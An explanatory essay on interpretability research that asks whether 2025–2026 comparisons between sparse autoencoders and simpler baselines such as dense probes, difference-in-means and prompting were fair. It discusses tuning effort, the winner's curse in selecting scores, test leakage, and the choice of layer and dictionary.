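# Are comparisons between sparse autoencoders and simple baselines fair?

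## What is compared with what, and what would make the comparison fair?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to describe what goes on inside a large language model. The language model works with long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely has a meaning a person could name. The SAE rewrites each list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry stands for something recognisable, such as French text or a mention of baseball. The method became popular in 2023 and grew into one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs.

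In 2025, several groups compared SAEs with much simpler methods for detecting whether a text contains some concept or pushing a model to write about it. The simpler methods mostly did better. How much we can conclude about SAEs from these results depends on how the groups set up the comparisons, and judging that requires some knowledge of how the methods work.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

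A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers (a few thousand in the models discussed here). The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer calculates an update for every token from that token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, and adds the update to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

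A token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation on "bar" is the same in both sentences, because the words that settle its meaning come later. The activations can reflect that the bar is a pub only from "closes" onwards. So a method that uses activations from one token may miss information available to a method that uses another token, and the same is true of layers.

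### From an activation to a sparse code

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ numbers. An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from the code:

$$z = f(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training determines the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. The function $f$ sets low values to zero. One common version zeroes every value below a threshold and leaves the rest unchanged.

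The code $z$ has $m$ entries, and each belongs to one latent. A latent has an activation on each token (its entry in $z$) and a direction in activation space (its row of $W_{\text{dec}}$). The number $m$ is the dictionary width, and it is far larger than $d$. A typical training loss, averaged over many tokens, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the number of latents active on the token, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. L0 is the average number of active latents per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. One of the SAEs used in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) has a width of 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114, so fewer than one latent in a thousand is active on an average token.

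In a toy example with invented numbers, the text is "The bar closes", each activation has two numbers, and the SAE has four latents, A to D. Their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) in both the encoder and the decoder. The $b$ vectors are zero, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Token | Activation | A | B | C | D | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (−0.9, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | (−0.9, 0) | 0.04 |
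| bar | (0.3, 2.0) | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 2.0) | 0.09 |
| closes | (1.5, 0.8) | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | (1.5, 0.8) | 0 |

On "bar" the encoder multiplies the activation by the four directions and gets 0.3, 2.0, −0.3 and −2.0. Only 2.0 passes the threshold, so only B is active. Someone reading many texts might find that B is active in text about drinking places and A in text about things that shut. On "closes" both A and B are active, because the activation there reflects the verb and the text before it. Four active latents over three tokens give an L0 of about 1.33.

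The weight $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept for sparsity. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss on "closes" is 0.2, and dropping B would raise it to 0.74 because the error would grow by 0.64. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss with both latents is 2, and dropping B would lower it to 1.64, so the heavier sparsity penalty would remove the drinking place from that token's code.

The code for "bar" leaves out the activation's 0.3. If that small number happened to mark an informal style of writing, a classifier could use it when given the activation but not when given the latents for that token.

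The training loss doesn't refer to drinking places or any other concept. People or other language models describe each latent afterwards by examining the texts on which it is active. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. This view helps show how similar the two sides of the comparison are, since both use directions in the same space but get them from different sources.

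### The rivals

A dense probe is a classifier on the raw activation, usually logistic regression. It computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

and reads $p$ as the probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the number $b$ until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier with different inputs: in place of $x$ it gets the activations of $k$ selected latents.

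Difference in means requires no fitting at all. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, define it as the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones:

$$w = \text{mean}(x^+) - \text{mean}(x^-)$$

For detection, the score is the product $w \cdot x$. Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs, in this case by replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the positive examples average (1.2, 1.0) and the negative ones average (−0.2, 0.6), subtracting gives the direction $w$ = (1.4, 0.4). The activation on "closes" in the table then scores 1.5 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 2.42, and the one on "bar" scores 1.22.

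An SAE can steer in the same way, with a latent's decoder direction in the place of $w$. Alternatively one can clamp the latent, that is, force its activation to a chosen value $\alpha$. If the researcher also keeps the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct, the edit comes to

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_i)\,d_i$$

where $z_i$ is the latent's current activation and $d_i$ its direction. Clamping B to 3 on "bar" would turn (0.3, 2.0) into (0.3, 3.0) and leave the stray 0.3 alone.

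Prompting needs no access to activations. To detect a concept, Wu and colleagues ask a language model to rate from 0 to 2 how strongly a text shows it. To steer, they have a language model write an instruction to include the concept, and they put this instruction in front of the user's request.

Detection studies usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The exception is the pair with 0.4 and 0.6. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on how the examples are ranked, so it doesn't require choosing a score above which an example counts as positive.

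### Why the results are in dispute

Most of the case against SAEs comes from three 2025 reports. Kantamneni and colleagues found across 113 datasets that adding SAE probes to a set of standard classifiers brought no consistent gain. Wu and colleagues called SAEs "not competitive" in both detection and steering. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that SAEs did worse than dense probes at detecting harmful requests, and gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority as a result. Critics replied that the tests were unfair to SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that SAEs steer much better when labelled data guide the choice of latents, though still not as well as prompting. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's summary of their study, called it unfair to use one layer for every task. The respondent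 agreed in principle but doubted that it made much difference. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks thinks the probing tests are weak evidence about SAEs as such, because even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not beat a dense probe by much.

### Three questions that one score cannot answer together

Some of this dispute is about experimental detail, and some arises because people want different things from the same experiment. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make a similar diagnosis in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They distinguish, among other things, usefulness on a task from faithfulness to the model's actual computation, and note that success at one does not imply success at the other. Comparisons with simple baselines involve three questions that should be kept separate.

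**Would a practitioner gain by adding SAEs to the available tools?** Someone who wants to flag harmful requests has no reason to care how a method produces its score. A fair test therefore uses baselines as good as a competent person could make them, and measures whether adding SAEs improves the final result. Kantamneni and colleagues built their study around this question and call the design a "quiver of arrows". An SAE could score lower on average than a dense probe and still pass this test if it did better on some tasks and the practitioner could tell in advance which ones. It could also come a close second on every task and add nothing.

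**Does the SAE's code hold the information in usable form?** Latents are a function of the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. They can lose some, as the 0.3 on "bar" showed, or make what remains easier to find. One way to measure the loss is to compare a probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction with one trained on the original activation. Smith and colleagues did this for harmful intent, using a public SAE. The original probe was almost perfect on both ordinary test prompts and an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, whose prompts differed in kind from the training examples. Using the reconstruction lowered the score by 0.0018 on the ordinary prompts and 0.048 on the OOD test. So the code kept nearly all the information needed to detect harmful intent in familiar prompts, but lost some that was needed for unfamiliar ones. A probe restricted to a few latents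 tests whether the surviving information is usable, since that information may be in one latent or spread over hundreds. A fair test here changes only the representation and keeps everything else fixed, including the token, the layer and the type of classifier.

**Are the latents the concepts that the model uses?** This was the most ambitious hope for SAEs, though Smith and colleagues doubt that a single true set of concepts exists. Good detection and successful steering don't establish that the latents are the model's concepts, as an example from Lamsiyah and colleagues shows. In the example, a model's activation has three numbers, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the whole difference comes from the third number. The direction (1, 1, 0) separates A from B because the first number differs.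 Copying A's component along that direction into B's activation gives (1, 1, 0), which raises B's output to 1, the same as A's. The direction therefore works for both detection and steering, but the model never used it to tell the two inputs apart, because the first number has no effect on the output and the second is zero for both inputs until someone edits it.

Experimental evidence supports the same caution. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares normal SAEs with versions in which part of the network stays at or near its random starting values. The fully trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 when a single latent served as a probe, and in 20 of 30 for causal editing. With three training runs per variant, the experiment could easily miss a modest gap, so the remaining comparisons do not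 prove that the variants perform equally well. However, they make it hard to infer from a respectable probing score that training has uncovered the model's own concepts.

A set-up that suits one of these questions can be wrong for another. If someone wants a poem about baseball, prompting is an obvious baseline, and leaving it out would make the SAE look better than it should. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that including it can still seem unfair, because developers trained the model specifically to follow instructions. They have a point if the aim is to learn whether a latent captures baseball inside the model, since doing worse than a prompt is then hardly any evidence either way.

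The choice of target raises a similar problem. In the discussion where Marks made his objection, another reader complained that the harmful-intent test starts from a human concept and then looks for it in the model. The reader compared this with a general commanding foreign troops whose idea of honour differs slightly from the general's. Understanding their idea would help the general predict their behaviour, but would help much less in getting them to fight honourably by the general's standards. An SAE that perfectly captured the model's version of "harmful intent" could lose points wherever the human labels disagree with it. That scoring is fair for a practitioner who needs the human concept, but unfair as a test of whether the latent matches the model's concept.

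Even data cleaning can affect whether the comparison is fair. Smith and colleagues noticed from their SAE's latents that only the harmless examples in an early dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by detecting question marks. They removed such spurious cues before training either kind of probe. Giving both probes the same clean data is right for comparing representations. But the dense probe then benefited from cleaning that the SAE made easier, and a practitioner deciding whether to get an SAE would want to count that help as a benefit of the SAE. The team say this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs, though they think they could have found the cues without one, given more time.

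### What the two sides can have in common

Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for experiments that fix the model, the layer, the split of the data, the labels and the tuning budget, and then vary one factor at a time. Together with two choices specific to probing, the tokens and the number of inputs, that gives the following list of things to match:

- **Data:** the texts for training, for choosing between settings and for the final test.
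- **Labels:** the number of labelled examples, and whether each side may use them, including for picking latents.
- **Tuning:** how many settings and variants the researchers try for each method, and on which data they pick the best.
- **Tokens seen:** the last token alone, or all the tokens of a text.
- **Layer:** the point in the model from which the activations come.
- **Number of inputs:** $k$ latents on one side, and all the numbers in an activation on the other.

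## How much tuning does each side get, and who picks the winner?

Every classifier has settings that somebody must choose, and a method can lose a comparison because nobody looked for good ones. If a researcher tries fifty versions of one method and only one of another, the comparison partly measures the researcher's effort. The researcher must also choose which version's score to report, and choosing by the final test scores makes the result depend partly on luck. Kantamneni and colleagues describe both kinds of choice in detail, so their study helps show how much each one matters.

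### The design

They collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions are easy, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". Others would be hard for most people, such as whether a newspaper ran a given headline on its front page. The texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens. Every test set has at least 100 examples, and the average is 1,945.

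The main experiments use Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. The authors take the activation on the last token at one fixed layer and train five kinds of baseline classifier on it:

- logistic regression, with an L2 penalty that discourages large weights
- PCA regression, which first compresses the activation to the few directions along which activations vary most
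- nearest neighbours, which lets the most similar training examples vote
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron, that is, a small neural network

Each of the five methods gets ten settings. Logistic regression gets ten penalty strengths spanning ten orders of magnitude, and nearest neighbours gets ten values for the number of neighbours, up to 100. XGBoost and the neural network each have several hyperparameters, so the authors drew ten random combinations for each.

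The SAE probes use only logistic regression, with an L1 penalty that pushes many weights to zero. Their inputs are the $k$ latents whose average activations differ most between positive and negative training examples. There are six SAE probes, one for each combination of three SAE widths and two values of $k$ (16 and 128).

To choose among settings, they need validation data, meaning labelled examples that the classifier doesn't train on and that aren't in the test set. With more than 128 training examples, they set aside 20% for this. With 13 to 128, they divide the examples into six parts and hold out each part in turn, and with 4 to 12, they hold out two examples at a time. Two or three examples are too few to hold any out, so they score each setting on the same examples the classifier trained on.

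### The quiver test

The comparison itself, the "quiver of arrows", imitates a practitioner who tries everything in the toolkit and uses whatever looks best. For each dataset it goes like this:

1. Tune each baseline method by picking the setting with the highest validation AUC.
2. Pick the tuned baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its AUC on the test set.
3. Add the SAE probes to the toolkit and repeat both steps.
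4. Subtract the baseline toolkit's test AUC from the larger toolkit's test AUC.

If $P$ is the set of baselines and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the benefit of having SAEs is

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P \cup S} - \text{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P}$$

where each term is the test AUC of whichever method won on the validation data.

Here is an example with invented scores for three datasets. On the first, the SAE probe beats the best baseline by 0.93 to 0.91 in validation and by 0.92 to 0.90 in the test, so $\Delta$ is 0.02. On the second, it wins validation by 0.89 to 0.88 but scores only 0.86 in the test, where the baseline would have scored 0.89, so $\Delta$ is −0.03. On the third, it loses in validation, so the practitioner never uses it and $\Delta$ is exactly 0, even if it would have had the best test score. The average $\Delta$ is about −0.003.

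### What happened in the five conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues didn't expect SAE probes to win when data was plentiful and clean, because the SAE's code loses some information. They hoped a small set of meaningful latents would help when a dense probe is hard to train, so they made the task harder in four ways.

| Condition | What the authors varied | What they compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
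| Standard | Nothing: up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | SAE probes win validation on 14 of 113 datasets; average test AUC falls slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples, in 20 steps | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | Positives from 5% to 95% of examples, in 19 steps | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
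| Label noise | 0 to 50% of training labels flipped, in 11 steps | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind, on 8 datasets | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe often worse |

In standard conditions, adding SAEs to the toolkit does not change which probe is selected on 99 datasets, so $\Delta$ is zero there. The slight fall comes entirely from the 14 datasets where an SAE probe scored highest in validation.

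With scarce data, SAE probes win validation far more often, but that count means little because several methods classify all the validation examples perfectly, and the authors broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. This rule helps the toolkit with SAEs only if SAE probes really are better when data is scarce. If they are worse, each tie hurts the toolkit's performance, which giving ties to logistic regression would have avoided. Small validation sets also produce ties in automatic prompt improvement. In one experiment in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), six to nine candidates tied for the best score on 16 validation items, and the program kept the first.

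For label noise, the paper does not use the quiver to choose a method, because the validation labels are wrong as often as the training labels. It instead compares logistic regression directly with one SAE probe (width 16,000, $k$ = 128), on the grounds that a practitioner would fall back on a method that had worked well elsewhere.

The authors call their OOD test "covariate shift". For example, they translated the texts of three datasets into other languages, and in others they changed names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Validation data resemble the training texts, so they would be misleading here too, and the authors again tested a single SAE probe. They chose its SAE because descriptions of its latents were already available, although less sparse SAEs had done better in their earlier trials. That choice tends to disadvantage the SAE side. The test is also small,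 with only eight datasets of 300 test examples each.

They also checked whether the SAE probes did badly on unfamiliar texts because they relied on irrelevant latents. For three of the datasets, they had a language model rank the probe's eight latents by relevance, then retrained the probe without the low-ranked ones. This raised the OOD score by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, but did not help on the third. Both gains were much smaller than the loss from changing the kind of text. In one case the problem was the relevant latent itself, a latent for living rooms that had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones.

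SAE probes again brought no overall gain when the experiments on standard conditions, scarce data, class imbalance and label noise were repeated on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They did have a clear advantage on a few datasets where they hadn't had one on Gemma.

### Which side did the set-up favour?

The two sides may have had similar amounts of tuning, even though there were five baseline methods and only one type of SAE classifier. If each of the six SAE probes went through ten penalty strengths, as the authors describe for their methods generally, the SAE side had 60 candidates per dataset and the baselines had 50. The authors varied the type of classifier for the baselines, and the dictionary and number of latents for the SAE probes. They never trained XGBoost or a neural network on latents, so the study doesn't show how well more flexible combinations of latents could perform.

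That gap probably matters little for the main result. Logistic regression was most often the best baseline in standard conditions, and averaged over the datasets, it beat SAE probes in all five conditions. The SAE probes are essentially the same type of classifier, with a different penalty and different inputs.

The authors point out that having six SAE probes can hurt the SAE side in the quiver test, because each extra probe is another chance for a misleadingly high validation score. To rule this out as the explanation, they also compared the best-performing SAE probe directly with the baseline, without any selection on validation data, and the SAE probe still did worse.

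The authors shortlisted SAEs by average test AUC from the many that Gemma Scope offers at different widths and sparsities, which clearly favoured the SAEs. They call this a "slight leakage of test data" and defend it as the kind of rule of thumb they might pass on to a practitioner. The leak is small because the average covers so many datasets. If chance shifts the score on a single dataset by about 0.02, it shifts an average over 113 independent datasets by about 0.02/√113, or 0.002. On Llama the authors used the same SAE throughout, so no such shortlist could help, and the SAEs did no better relative to the baselines. The choice of layer favoured the baselines, since the authors picked the one where the baselines did best.

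### How luck gets into a winning score

A test score is an estimate, since another sample of test texts would give a slightly different number. When someone reports the highest of several scores, that score tends to be inflated by chance. Economists call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of language model rankings, traces the idea to auctions of oil leases, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the amount of oil.

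Suppose two probes both have a true AUC of 0.90, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average is 0.90 in expectation. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02, and the expected distance is that figure times √(2/π). Half of this is 0.02/√π, so

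$$E[\max] = 0.90 + \frac{0.02}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.911$$

With ten such probes, the expected maximum is about 0.931. If a researcher tried one baseline and ten versions of a new method, all equally good, and reported the best version, the new method would seem to beat the baseline by 0.03.

An error of 0.02 is realistic. A test set of 300 examples, half of them positive, gives roughly that error at this AUC, while 1,945 examples would give about 0.007. The two probes' errors usually aren't independent, though, because both are tested on the same texts, and a text that is hard for one is often hard for the other. With an error of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.75, the expected bonus for the better of two probes is about 0.006, half what it would be if the errors were independent.

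Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this kind of luck on 2,047 tabular datasets. Choosing among model configurations by test performance raised the reported AUC by 0.040 on average, and raised it on 92% of the datasets. Keeping the best of several random seeds, which doesn't change the method, added 0.045. The seed effect disappeared once a dataset had about 5,000 examples. Roth leaves open whether the figures carry over to text, but gains of this size would be larger than most of the reported differences between SAEs and baselines.

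Choosing the winner on one set of examples and reporting its score on another removes this bias. If ten probes each have a true AUC of 0.90, the winner's validation score will still be too high, but its expected test AUC is 0.90.

Validation can still pick the wrong method. In standard conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues had about 205 validation examples, which again means an error of about 0.02 at an AUC of 0.90. An SAE probe that is truly 0.01 worse than the best baseline would then come out ahead in validation 36% of the time if the errors were independent, and 24% of the time if their correlation were 0.75. Each time, the practitioner would lose 0.01 of AUC, so adding a method to the toolkit can make its results slightly worse.

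Sometimes the version that scores best during selection really is better. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the same kinds of probe from many random starting points and kept those that did well in validation. These also did better on the test set, which contained different prompts, so some starting points led to better probes. Trying many versions is fine as long as researchers choose the winner and measure its performance on separate data.

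### The early success that disappeared

Some months before the paper, its two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, published a much more hopeful post, originally titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!* It covered over 60 datasets. Across datasets and training sizes, the SAE probe had a higher test AUC than the best baseline in 27% of cases, rising to 35% with fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the training labels flipped, it won on at least 40% of the datasets, and on more than 60% at higher noise levels. The authors concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

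Test scores influenced the choices on both sides. In the scarce-data experiments, the authors picked the best of the five baselines by test AUC, and said openly that they were cheating to make the baselines stronger. They also chose one SAE because it beat the baselines most often in the test. The first leak favors the baselines and the second favors the SAE, so it's hard to say what their net effect is.

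Counting wins can mislead even without a leak. If an SAE probe were truly 0.02 worse than the baseline on every dataset, and both scores had independent errors of 0.02, the probe would still score higher 24% of the time. A 27% win rate is therefore possible even if the SAE is not the better tool on any dataset. The wins would be useful only if someone could predict on which datasets they will occur.

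In the summary that accompanied the paper, Subhash and Josh recall their excitement about wins on "very noisy datasets", which they got by taking the maximum over the test scores. When they later used validation AUC to choose between the SAE and the baseline, they could no longer reliably find the better method, and they decided that they had been "probably correct by chance". They added a note to the old post saying that SAE probes are not a useful addition to the toolkit after all.

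That answer is enough for a practitioner, but it is weaker evidence on whether the latents make a concept easier to learn from bad labels, because a real advantage can fail to show up on a noisy validation set. When half of the labels are flipped at random, validation scores can't show which method is better. The paper's direct comparison under label noise is better evidence, since it doesn't need a validation set to choose between the two methods. In that comparison, the SAE probe still scored higher in many individual cases, but it did poorly as the noise increased, whereas in the early post its advantage had grown with the noise.

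Selection alone may not explain that reversal. Between the post and the paper, the authors also added datasets, moved from an SAE with a million latents to one with 16,000, and replaced the L2 penalty on the SAE probe with an L1 penalty. Nobody has reported which of these changes mattered. In their own summary of the work, Smith and colleagues still credited SAE probes with an advantage when labels are highly corrupted, which fits the early post better than the final paper. The case against SAE probes is therefore less settled under heavy label noise than for clean data.

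### What would equal effort mean?

Several times, Kantamneni and Engels had a promising result for SAEs, then worked harder on the baseline and saw the advantage shrink or vanish. This happened with the noisy datasets, when they pooled over tokens, and when they searched for faults in datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that more work on SAE probes might put the probes ahead, but insist that "equivalent effort" should go into the baselines.

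The demand is reasonable, and the project's history supports it. But if a researcher strengthens the baseline after every SAE success and stops as soon as the baseline leads, the comparison can only end with the baseline ahead. To avoid that, the researcher would have to fix the effort for each side beforehand or keep improving the SAE side after it falls behind.

A defender of SAEs can also argue that equal effort today is itself unfair. People have been refining logistic regression for decades, while SAEs became popular only in 2023, so an hour of work should improve SAEs more than it improves logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study by Gallifant and colleagues (2025) in which SAE probes beat the baselines after several changes, including using the entire dictionary and all the tokens in a text. However, the baselines in that study used only one token. When Kantamneni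 and colleagues tried another of the changes, reducing each latent to on or off, their probes got worse.

Smith and colleagues made the fullest attempt to give the SAE side extra help. Their first results on harmful requests were disappointing, and they suspected this was because the SAEs had not been trained on real conversations. To make the comparison fair, they trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned existing ones. They tried several variants, including one that reset some latents so they could learn new concepts and one that added the probe's training prompts to the data. Training on conversations closed about half of the gap to the dense probe, which had needed no comparable help, and the variants made no significant difference beyond that.

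So the public SAEs did have room for improvement, and testing only those would have made SAEs look worse than necessary. But they still fell well short of the baselines, even when improved by a team that had built many of them. Smith and colleagues can't tell whether the remaining gap reflects poor SAE training or a deeper problem with the method. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a newer type that beats older SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, but improves on them only marginally on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

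The maturity argument also depends on dense probes having little left to gain, which is doubtful. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, an automated program-search system, to look for better designs for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It found one that outperformed the other baselines. A large budget would help both sides, and it isn't obvious which would gain more.

Fairness also depends on what counts as effort. Counting only the work on a given task leaves out training the SAE, which someone must do before anyone can build an SAE probe. When Marks defended SAEs against the probing results, another commenter replied that SAEs were still underperforming relative to the field's investment. Counting the whole investment is right for a laboratory deciding what to fund, but someone using a free public SAE can ignore that investment because others have already made it.

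### Attempts to equalise the tuning

Some researchers give both sides identical settings. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), the sparse and ordinary probes have the same architecture and hyperparameters. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) does the same for image classifiers, with one linear layer on the original representation and one on the SAE's code. The SAE version was 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points ahead on four of the five test sets and 8.8 points behind on the other.

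Identical settings can still treat the two sides unequally. A penalty that suits a few thousand dense numbers may be far too weak or too strong for a sparse code that is many times longer. The vision study also matched only the classifiers' settings. It tried SAEs with a wide range of sparsity levels and sizes, which the original representation doesn't have as settings to tune.

The alternative is to tune each side separately by the same procedure. For the SAE side, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests six penalty strengths by five-fold cross-validation and repeats the choice of latents within each fold, so the held-out examples don't influence it. This precaution is more important for SAE probes than for dense ones because, among 131,000 latents, a few will separate a small set of examples by luck. If the held-out examples helped to choose those latents, the validation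 score will be too high.

Roth found that this error hardly mattered on typical tables but added 0.018 to the AUC on average where there were many inputs relative to the number of examples. An SAE with 131,000 latents and 1,024 training examples is a far more extreme case. In a quiver test, the inflated score would hurt the SAE side, because the practitioner would use SAE probes on datasets where a baseline was better.

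Even when researchers choose settings separately for each method, they may choose from different options. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a test of steering a model towards a chosen language. The difference-in-means direction scored 84.5 when computed from raw activations and 42.3 when computed from SAE latents. But the raw version used layer 20 and the SAE version used layer 25, and these were chosen from different sets of layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the raw pipeline was better, but that the difference can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

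*SynthSAEBench* (2026), by contrast, gives the baseline a very large amount of labelled data and tuning. Its data are synthetic, so the true features are known. It trains the baseline probes on a large share of two million activations and chooses each feature's decision threshold separately from 499 options. The probes reached a mean F1 score of 0.974, where 1 is perfect, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. This gap shows how well probes can do with that much data and tuning, and a practitioner with fifty labelled examples can't expect the same advantage.

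A more direct test of the maturity argument would vary the tuning budget. Researchers could try 10, 50 and then 250 settings for each side, choose the winners on validation data, and plot test AUC against the number of settings. If the SAE curve kept rising after the dense one levelled off, the existing comparisons would have stopped tuning too early. Plotting test AUC against hours of SAE training would show whether better SAEs could close the gap that remains after better probe tuning.

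## Do the chosen layer, dictionary width and sparsity favour one side?

Tuning a method has limited benefit if the activations at the chosen layer represent the concept in a form that suits the other method. A dense probe needs only a layer, while an SAE probe also needs a dictionary trained on that layer with a particular width and L0. The choices of layer, width and L0 can each change the score.

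### Why a layer can suit one method better

A concept can be easy to find at one layer and hard at another. In the first layers, an activation mostly reflects the token itself and little of the surrounding text. In the last layers, it increasingly reflects the model's prediction of the next token. For *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) wanted a layer with many features that wasn't yet specialised for this prediction, so they trained their SAEs five sixths of the way into GPT-4 series models.

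Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model represents baseball differently at two layers. At layer A there is one baseball direction, and texts about baseball score two standard deviations higher along it than other texts. At layer B there are 400 independent cues, such as team names, statistics and American cities, and each is only a tenth of a standard deviation higher in texts about baseball. If the SAE has one latent per cue, a probe that adds up $n$ of the cues separates the two groups by $0.1\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. For normally distributed scores this gives

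$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{0.1\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With enough labelled examples to learn good weights, the AUCs are:

| Probe | Layer A: one strong direction | Layer B: 400 weak cues |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| SAE probe, 128 latents | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| SAE probe, 16 latents | 0.92 | 0.61 |

The dense probe can add up all 400 cues, so it does equally well at both layers. Someone who chose the layer using dense probes would have no reason to prefer layer A, even though the SAE probe with 16 latents gains 0.31 there.

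The layer also matters when labels are scarce. With 64 training examples, difference in means would reach an AUC of only about 0.70 at either layer, because it has to estimate an average for each of the 400 numbers in an activation from very little data. A single baseball latent at layer A would still reach 0.92 if the researcher picked the right latent. Kantamneni and colleagues hoped to find this advantage with scarce data, and in this example an SAE can have it only at layer A.

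### One layer for 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because their baselines did best there on average. They then chose SAEs only from those available at that layer, which may not be the layer where SAE probes do best.

Demian Till objected to the fixed layer in a comment, arguing that a model could easily represent a task's concept with a few linear features at some other layer. An SAE probe at the wrong layer would then lose far more than the baselines, which can combine many weakly related features or use nonlinear methods to build better ones. Till proposed expanding the quiver test to include every method at each of several layers. The respondent in the thread under Subhash and Josh's post conceded that a fixed layer "favours probes somewhat over SAEs", but would be surprised if the difference were big. Neither gave a measurement of the difference.

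No published probing comparison seems to have settled the question by choosing the layer separately for each task and method. Some indirect evidence exists, but it is inconclusive.

On Llama-3.1-8B, Kantamneni and colleagues again tried the baselines at various layers. The baselines did best at layer 16, about halfway through the model, but only by a slim margin. The choice of layer could still matter more for SAE probes. In the baseball example, the dense probe did equally well at two layers where the SAE probe's performance differed greatly. There are no matching layer-by-layer results for SAE probes on Llama-3.1-8B.

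Some results for single latents at layer 20 are more informative. For each dataset, the SAE with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114 was searched for the single latent that worked best as a probe. One latent recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, and another recognised basketball players with 0.943. Another layer could hardly improve on the result for places in Italy. But the best latent for headlines from the Obama years reached only 0.782, and the best for questions about people's beliefs only 0.638. For tasks like these, a better latent may exist at another layer, or there may not be one at any layer.

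Till's remedy would also help the baselines, because they too could use a different layer for each task, so it would favour SAEs only if they gained more. With five layers, the six SAE probes would also become thirty, making it more likely that one scores best on validation by chance. With a dozen training examples, validation scores could hardly be used to choose a layer. Giving each side its own default layer, chosen by its average score on other datasets, would be simpler.

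The respondent's guess is most plausible under standard conditions, where the dense probe has enough data to combine weak cues and the SAE probe has little room to do better. It is less plausible when data is scarce, because a clean latent could then make a large difference, and a layer chosen for the baselines may not have one.

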